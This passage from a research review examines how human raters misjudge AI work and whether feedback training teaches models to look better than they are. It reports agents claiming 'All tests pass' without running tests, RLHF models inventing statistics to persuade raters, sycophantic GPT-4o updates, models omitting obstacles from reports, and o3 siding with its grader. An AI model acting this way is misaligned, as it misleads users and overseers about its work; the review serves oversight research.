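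They call the result, 27%, a false positive rate. That term usually means the share of real failures that someone labels as successes, but here it means the share of labelled successes that a second person rejected. Among the attempts in the collection where the agent stopped on its own, the original experts labelled 312 as successes and 283 as failures. If 27% of the success labels were wrong and all the failure labels were right, about 83 of 366 real failures were labelled as successes, a false positive rate in the usual sense of about 23%.

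Because the sample is small (eight out of 30), the share in the wider group could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The second expert also knew that every attempt had already passed once, and applied the guidelines of Rosset and colleagues, which may be stricter than the original ones. Some of the eight may therefore reflect a different standard, although a phone screenshot submitted as a desktop one should probably fail under either.

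The original experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, but Wang and colleagues point out that this was measured on only one subset. If the experts made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each was wrong about 6% of the time. With roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, about two of the 30 labelled successes should have been mistaken, but the recheck found eight. Different guidelines or mistakes that the original experts shared could explain the gap, and high agreement doesn't rule out either.

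### The agent's own account

Many users start with the message the agent writes when it finishes, not with screenshots or logs. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with what coding agents had done, using 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. The software that runs the agent logs every action automatically, so the log provides a check on the agent's account.

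On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This share is low mainly because reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims, each of which the researchers matched to at most one action. Four out of 59 is about 7%, and covering every action would take at least one claim per action.

About 63% of the claims in the reports described an action, 32% described a result, such as a fixed bug, and only 5% were about something the agent had not done. Readers will therefore seldom learn from a report which checks the agent skipped.

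In some reports, the agent claimed results without taking the action that would establish them. In one, it wrote "All tests pass", but the log shows that it had only read files and searched the text of the tests. In another, it said the changes were on the remote server, but the log contained no command to send them there.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how often this happens. They used an AI model to decide whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model marked 67% of these claims as supported, while the human check found support for only 36%. Neither figure applies to reports in general, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover different kinds of verdict. An unsupported claim may still be true, for instance if the tests had passed in an earlier session. Even with the log, though, the model accepted too many of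 the agents' claims, and a user who reads only the report has less evidence to judge by.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the agent's original plan instead of what it did. They sorted planned, logged and reported steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

lean toward the plan = share of the report that fits the plan − share that fits the log

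where steps fit if they occur in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads it, edits it twice and stops. If the report says that it read, edited and tested, all three reported steps fit the plan and two fit the log, so the lean is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

The median lean was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. They leaned further toward the plan when the agent had departed further from it, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation may come from how the researchers built the two measures. For example, if a log contains no commands, a plan that included one is further from the log, and a report that mentions one fits the log less well. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report changed the result little, but the researchers didn't adjust for which types of action the log contained.

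Reports also gave little warning of trouble. The share of actions they left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show how much these omissions would change a rater's judgement.

### What raters expect of the agent

Dandekar and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities change their votes. In the experiment, they showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

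Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time. In one the car drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. The researchers recruited 259 people, removed those who failed attention checks, and analysed 46 from each group.

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video. The experiment shows that opposite videos can lead people to vote differently, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary rater's expectations are from the truth.

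Dandekar and colleagues counted only answers given with extreme confidence, to screen out careless responses. But the videos may have changed how confident people felt, and so which answers counted. The written comments give some support to the researchers' explanation, since GPT-4 rated people's descriptions of the car's abilities as more negative after the crash video.

These votes were not necessarily mistakes. Everyone saw the same kinds of clip and may have seen them accurately, and caution makes sense for a car that is likely to slip. To find out which expectations lead to the best training, the researchers simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. Some agents made a share of their moves at random, and the simulated raters had different beliefs about that share. Higher scores are better:

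| Agent's random moves | Score if raters assume none | Score if raters assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped with agents that slipped more often, because raters who assumed perfect control approved of walking along the cliff edge. When 10% of an agent's moves were random, however, raters did better by assuming it never slipped. Too much pessimism also lowered scores. An agent that never slipped scored only 1.71 when raters thought 30% of its moves were random.

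Expectations could also affect how raters fill gaps in a trace, but the driving experiment didn't test this. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the agent can currently do. They warn that a developer who hid the failures could use the same method to steer votes.

### How fast the work felt

Even people who take part in the work can misjudge what AI did for them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools.

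Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even at the low end of that interval, their estimates were more than 20 percentage points too favourable.

Estimating how much time AI saved is a different task from voting on a preference pair. The developers had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without AI, which none of them had seen, whereas a rater can look at both options. Research on the peak-end rule also found that people tend to neglect duration when they look back on an experience, and this weakness may not extend to judging quality. The study is still relevant to raters because the developers made a large error in one direction despite their expertise and close involvement.

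The developers may also have been thinking of work outside the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If AI helped more with those tasks, an overall impression of being faster could be partly right, even though it was wrong about the tasks in the trial.

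The slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both intervals include no effect (from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second). The true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. Tools have continued to improve since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach a result that took eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

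People's estimates have risen as well. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers said AI made them a median of three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or they may have overcorrected, but nobody can tell which from the survey because it didn't measure actual speed. When METR published the survey in May 2026, the first trial was the only study it knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people.

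## Training studies: whether models learn to look better than they are

Raters' mistakes affect a model only if it learns from them during training, as the robot hand did. The formal models predict this for an agent that fully maximises J_obs, the value its work appears to have, but a real reward model may not have learned the raters' mistakes. A few studies have tested this by training a language model on feedback and comparing it with the same model before that training.

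### What a training study has to show

A rise in approval is weak evidence that a model has learned to look better than it is, since the model may simply have improved. Researchers also need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the raters, such as a hidden answer key, and must show that approval rises while this measure stays flat or falls. The judges should be people, because a model can exploit a flaw in an automatic score in ways that wouldn't fool a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that learned to score highly on a standard automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries.

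The model must also have had a way to earn approval honestly. Let c be the share of its outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and f the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raising the share of correct answers by 10 points adds 4 points of approval. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 10 points more of them, adds 5. Persuasion raises approval slightly more than correctness here, even though these raters accept correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. If raters accepted only 10% of wrong answers, the same two changes would add 7 points and 5 points, so correctness would raise approval more.

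If raters accept correct and wrong answers equally often, a model can't raise its reward by becoming more correct. A model that can't work out the right answer also has no honest way to raise its reward. An experiment with either feature shows what training does when honesty doesn't help, which is only part of what most people want to know.

### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind, using two tasks and small models with seven billion parameters each. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests each.

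For the question-answering task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people had checked programs in a pilot. Those people wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation between one person's judgements and another's (0.63).

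The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and dismissed people who blindly agreed with the model during practice. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

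| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

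Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points in the first case and 18.3 points in the last, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the remaining errors could look more convincing because the model had learned to fix its obvious mistakes, even if it had learned nothing about persuasion.

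The approval and error figures also indicate that the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If the share of correct outputs didn't change, raters accepted about 14 more wrong programs in every 100 after training, and no more correct ones. In the first row, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and about five fewer correct ones, which left their judgments less accurate than a coin toss.

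Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

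The researchers then read the outputs and the raters' comments. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up before training was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's arguments also stopped contradicting themselves. The untrained model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

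After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one pair of wrong programs, raters rejected the untrained model's version, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but approved the trained model's version, which passed only 26.8%. They formed a false picture of the approved program from a few successful runs, much as the people judging web agents accepted work because the agent had set the right filters.

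As a control, Wen and colleagues trained both models on true correctness. The models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, so the misleading behaviour came from the flawed rewards and not from training itself. But approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer who looked only at approval would have missed the improvement in accuracy. The question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its explanations often left raters unsure.

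### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. The published starting model chose option B in 88.5% of cases. After they trained it, it gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

They traced this to the passages, mostly stories, which the code cut off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% of cases did not. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and could then only try to make its guess look good.

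The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore assess how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the story. In the formula above, a and f are then about equal, and becoming more correct adds almost nothing to the reward. A table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. A reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

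Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward after fixing these problems. They gave the whole story to both the language model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Training on this human-preference reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

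A further run makes the cause less clear. They kept the new model and the reasoning step but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, so the run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, yet it disappeared here with that information still missing. The new model or the reasoning step must have played some part, and they didn't have the computing budget to test these separately.

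Their definition is also stricter than Wen and colleagues', which required only that approval rise more than correctness. The reward seems to have risen in this last run too. If people had judged the answers, they might still have found them more convincing without the answers being more accurate.

The original researchers replied that both choices were realistic. They argued that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on very long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long document. They accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception, but still called the result unintended.

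The second argument is partly convincing. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a rater with three minutes could read only about a fifth of a typical passage. But raters can search for a name or check a quotation, and a reward model without the story can do neither. The argument is weaker as a defense of restricting the language model's access to the text. Hurried raters are normal in RLHF, but a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document.

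In the control run, which rewarded true correctness, the question-answering model did become more accurate. If that run used the same shortened stories, some honest improvement was possible, which would slightly weaken the criticism. The wording of the options may have hinted at the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the original study's human evaluation, so nobody has measured whether raters would accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also didn't retrain with the reward model based on judgements of arguments, although it wasn't given the story either and they expect it to have the same fault. They didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model toward dense, unreadable code.

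The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence. The model saw the full problem about two-thirds of the time, and a correct program always earned the reward. But the researchers wrote that reward to imitate careless checking, so the result shows what would happen if a reward model learned raters' habits exactly. The question-answering result shows only that a model with no honest way to improve can learn to persuade a reward model, and that the same arguments then persuade people. This could still matter wherever models face questions they can't answer.

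### Rating advice before and after acting on it

In a second line of work, the model has everything it needs to be honest. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies chatbots that give advice. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. But people usually rate a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, so they have to predict the consequences, and what the chatbot said influences their predictions. Training can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes.

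Their remedy is hindsight feedback, in which the rater learns what followed from the advice before judging it. Exposing people to the real consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the researchers have a language model predict what the user would do and what would result, and they show the rater this prediction. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

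The theory compares two estimates of value. The foresight value is the benefit the rater expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit estimated by a simulator that has not read the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by misdescribing a product, but this doesn't change the simulator's information about the product.

Liang and colleagues also prove how far ahead a rater needs to see. Suppose the rater sees N steps of consequences, values them correctly, and follows the standard choice rule. Later steps count for less by a factor γ each, and the reward in any one step lies between r_min and r_max. The probability of preferring A to B is then

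sigmoid(β(G(A) − G(B) ± e)), where e = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here, e is the most the unseen future could add to or subtract from the comparison. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, e is 9 if the rater sees only the present step, about 1.1 if they also see the next 20 steps, and less than 0.05 if they also see the next 50. A long enough view makes the vote as good as one based on the whole future. But the proof assumes the rater reads the consequences correctly, so it covers ignorance of the future but not constructive errors.

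The main experiment is a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often also wants the lowest price. There are three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot sees the full details, so the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying something without the required feature is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice is worth 1.

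A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared the service of two shops, providing 10,000 training comparisons. In one condition it judged straight after choosing a product. In the other, it first learned whether the product had the required feature. These are the results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | True value of the choice |
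|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When customers gave feedback on the spot, they were almost perfectly satisfied, but the true value they received averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their needs. As training went on, satisfaction rose and true value fell. The same pattern appeared in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

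In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but its details didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest one had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a test of recognising made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback.

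Liang and colleagues then let 200 people use the trained chatbots, 100 for each kind of feedback. People asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| What people reported or received | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
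|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, their ratings gave no useful sign of which chatbot was better. After they learned it, their ratings of the two chatbots differed by more than a point. A developer who collected only the first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good, although nearly two-thirds of one chatbot's users had regrets.

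This study meets most of the conditions for showing that training can teach a model to look better than it is. The chatbot had the facts, honest advice was possible, and real people experienced the difference. The main weakness is that a language model supplied all the training feedback. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. This is encouraging, but agreement in all ten would not be surprising even if the true agreement rate were only 75% or 80%.

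The shoppers also had no way to check what the chatbot told them, so even a perfectly attentive person would have believed the false claim about the television. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about raters who lack information, but little about raters who overlook information they have. Many products have public descriptions, which would make a false claim riskier for the chatbot.

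### How good the simulated outcomes must be

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback doesn't require accurate forecasts, a requirement that would make it of little use for most advice. Even if the simulator is wrong about the world, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its description as long as the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. The last row of the table of simulated results supports this. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, less accurately than the large one, the true value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

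A rough calculation shows how much accuracy is enough. Suppose good advice leads to a suitable product and false advice to an unsuitable one, and the simulator reports correctly which it was with probability s. The rater gives 1 for a reported success and −1 for a reported failure. On average, good advice then scores 2s − 1 and false advice scores the reverse, so good advice leads by 2(2s − 1). False advice may also please the rater for other reasons, such as a cheerful tone, by an amount m. Training favours good advice only if

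2(2s − 1) > m, or s > 1/2 + m/4

To move training in the right direction, a simulator has to be right only slightly more than half the time if m is close to zero, but more than 75% of the time if m is 1.

Whether the simulator's mistakes depend on the conversation matters more than how accurate it is. A simulator that reads the conversation may accept the chatbot's false claim and report that the television works as promised, which would bring back the original problem. Mistakes that don't depend on the conversation can also do harm. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training rewards the chatbot for recommending that brand, even though it doesn't reward lying about it.

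Outcomes are also easy to simulate in the shop, because the answer depends on whether a listed feature is present. Someone who asks whether to change careers or stop taking a medicine may not know for years whether the advice was good, and two capable simulators could disagree about whether it was. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

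Even an accurate simulation can leave something out. In one failure case from the study, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and described it as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and later confirmed that its racks were adjustable, but the hindsight included nothing about the cheaper machine. By the study's measure, the purchase was worth 770/950, or about 0.81, but the customer had no reason to give it less than the top rating. Hindsight had improved the rater's picture of the outcome, but the rating was still based on that picture.

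The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the simulated customer learned everything about all the options. This brought ratings and true value closer together. A developer can provide that information in a simulated shop, but in real use people seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies have reported similar problems in products, though without controlled experiments. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

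In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, an idea similar to hindsight feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI added that the update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and newer data. It believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes.

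Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just pushed the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks, so counting them was a poor way to find out whether they had become misleading.

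The episode doesn't show that users had a false picture of the answers. Some may simply have enjoyed the praise, while others may have believed ChatGPT when it called a poor business plan brilliant. OpenAI didn't say in its accounts how common each was.

Chandna and colleagues argue that feedback from users differs in an important way from feedback from paid raters. They accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that standard training on paid raters' judgements does so to the same degree. There are good reasons for this distinction. Users judge answers about their own lives, work and opinions, so flattery can influence their ratings. A paid rater comparing answers to a stranger's question has little reason to be pleased by praise for the stranger, and usually has guidelines to follow.

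Users have an advantage too, because they know what they wanted and may find out whether the advice worked. Paid raters almost never learn either of these things. But a user who rates an answer as soon as it appears doesn't yet know whether the advice worked. Asking the same user a week later would allow time to find out, and it would take less work than building a simulator, although many people wouldn't reply and those who did might not be typical.

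### Reports that leave out obstacles

A more recent case involves agents. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an independent commentary on the models' safety report, lists the omission of known obstacles among the report's main findings.

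This resembles the formal example in which training rewards an agent for hiding the error from a failed installation. But nobody has established that such a reward is why the models leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also advertises that the new models use fewer tokens, and a model that has learned to be brief will leave more out, including obstacles. An automatic grader that checks only the finished work could have the same effect, since it gives no credit for reporting a problem.

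OpenAI says that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduces the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when asked, so inability isn't the main cause. To find out whether human feedback is responsible, OpenAI could run the same tests on versions of the model saved before and after the training stage that uses it. If the omissions appeared only in the later versions, OpenAI could repeat that stage with raters who see a list of the obstacles. If the model then omitted less, that would suggest the raters' incomplete picture was a cause.

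### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more.

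The o3 experiment, unlike the other studies, suggests a general tendency to seek the grader's approval. The researchers supplied new beliefs about what the grader wanted, and later versions of the model were more inclined to act on them. Such a tendency could carry over to situations and graders that the model hasn't met before. A chatbot in a simulated shop, by contrast, can learn to exaggerate without representing a grader at all, because exaggerating earns reward and so becomes more common.

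If so, correcting a single mistake that raters make would not be enough. Once raters begin to check statistics, a model that had learned only to make them up should stop, but one that had learned to work out what its grader will approve of could move on to whatever the grader still doesn't check.

The experiment covers one training run, and because the model lacked safety training, the results are a poor guide to how a finished product behaves. The experiment also doesn't show anyone forming a false picture of the model's work. Siding with the grader does no harm when the grader sees the outcome accurately and wants what the user wants. It becomes harmful when the grader's picture is wrong, so if the tendency does grow with further training, the same grader error will do more harm in a heavily trained model than in a lightly trained one.

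## Trials of rater interfaces

A developer can try to reduce raters' errors without changing the training method, by changing what raters see or what they must do before they vote. To test such a change, researchers need outputs whose quality they already know, so that they can check whether raters' judgements become more accurate. Greater speed, confidence or agreement among raters doesn't show this, because an interface could produce quick, unanimous votes by steering everyone to the same answer regardless of its quality.

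*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four peer reviewers received the same AI-written critique of a paper. They scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see how good the paper was, or it may have anchored them all to one opinion. Without an independent measure of the paper's quality, the scores fit both explanations.

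### Comparing answers claim by claim

Raters comparing two long answers skip many of the words and have to remember one answer while reading the other. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests an interface designed to help with both problems. GPT-4 splits each sentence into short claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original wording where it can. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. The full answers stay on the screen, and raters can open or close the list of claims.

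Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated raters, using 50 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. A language model scored the helpfulness of each answer, either as a whole or claim by claim. The simulated rater then chose between the two answers based on their scores, using the standard choice rule with β ranging from 0 (random) to 10 (almost always the higher score). Scoring claim by claim was more accurate whenever β was below 2, and the version with both ranking and links did best.

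Part of this advantage may come from how the simulation adds up claim scores. The paper describes an answer's score as the average over its claims, but the formula gives the sum. Suppose two answers score 0.7 and 0.6 as wholes. A rater with β = 1 picks the better one 52% of the time. If each answer is instead split into ten claims, with every claim scoring 0.7 in one answer and 0.6 in the other, the totals are 7 and 6, and the same rater picks the better answer 73% of the time. Adding up the scores has the same effect here as multiplying β by ten, although the simulated rater understands the answers no better.

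In the main trial, 160 people recruited online each judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the reference label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029), or about one extra match for every four people. They took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF. The gain in matches was larger, 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 people who were less certain of their answers.

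But the reference labels were earlier raters' votes, so the trial doesn't show that people moved closer to the truth. If an earlier rater had missed a false statement, anyone who noticed it and voted the other way would count as wrong. DxHF could also have directed people to the same claims that swayed the earlier raters. The trial used only ten pairs, so even a few bad labels could have affected the result.

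In a further trial, 36 people compared the full interface with versions that lacked either the links or the grey shading. They rated the full version most useful, and its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other two. Each version received 108 judgements, and the published percentages correspond to 72 matches for the full version, 71 without links and 68 without shading.

The shading could make some errors harder to notice. If an answer contains a false statement that strays from the question, DxHF will probably print it in pale grey, and raters may skip it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce its own bias. They also say the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole.

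### Following an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgements with known answers. They studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser and leaves a trace of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

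In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace and could step in to correct the agent. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts got it wrong. In six of these attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the people noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items added to a shopping basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

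Some people had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. A better display might not have helped this person, who had already seen the problem.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as a diagram. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification design listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. People could still open the full trace before saying whether the agent's answer was correct.

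| Design | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may simply have had the errors that were easiest to find.

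People's explanations are more informative than these small differences. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A reasonable approach is usually weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow a good plan and still misread a price. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and 95% of successful attempts and 80% of failed ones look sensible. A sensible-looking attempt then has only a 54% chance of having succeeded. The flowchart emphasised the plan and left out most of the details where such errors occur.

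But people also struggled without the process. Several found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done. They also opened the full trace more often with it than with the other designs. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the lists of requirements and assumptions directly to the trace. Clicking a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted.

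Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
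| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Total correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 only because people had rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace. People who missed errors were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new interface.

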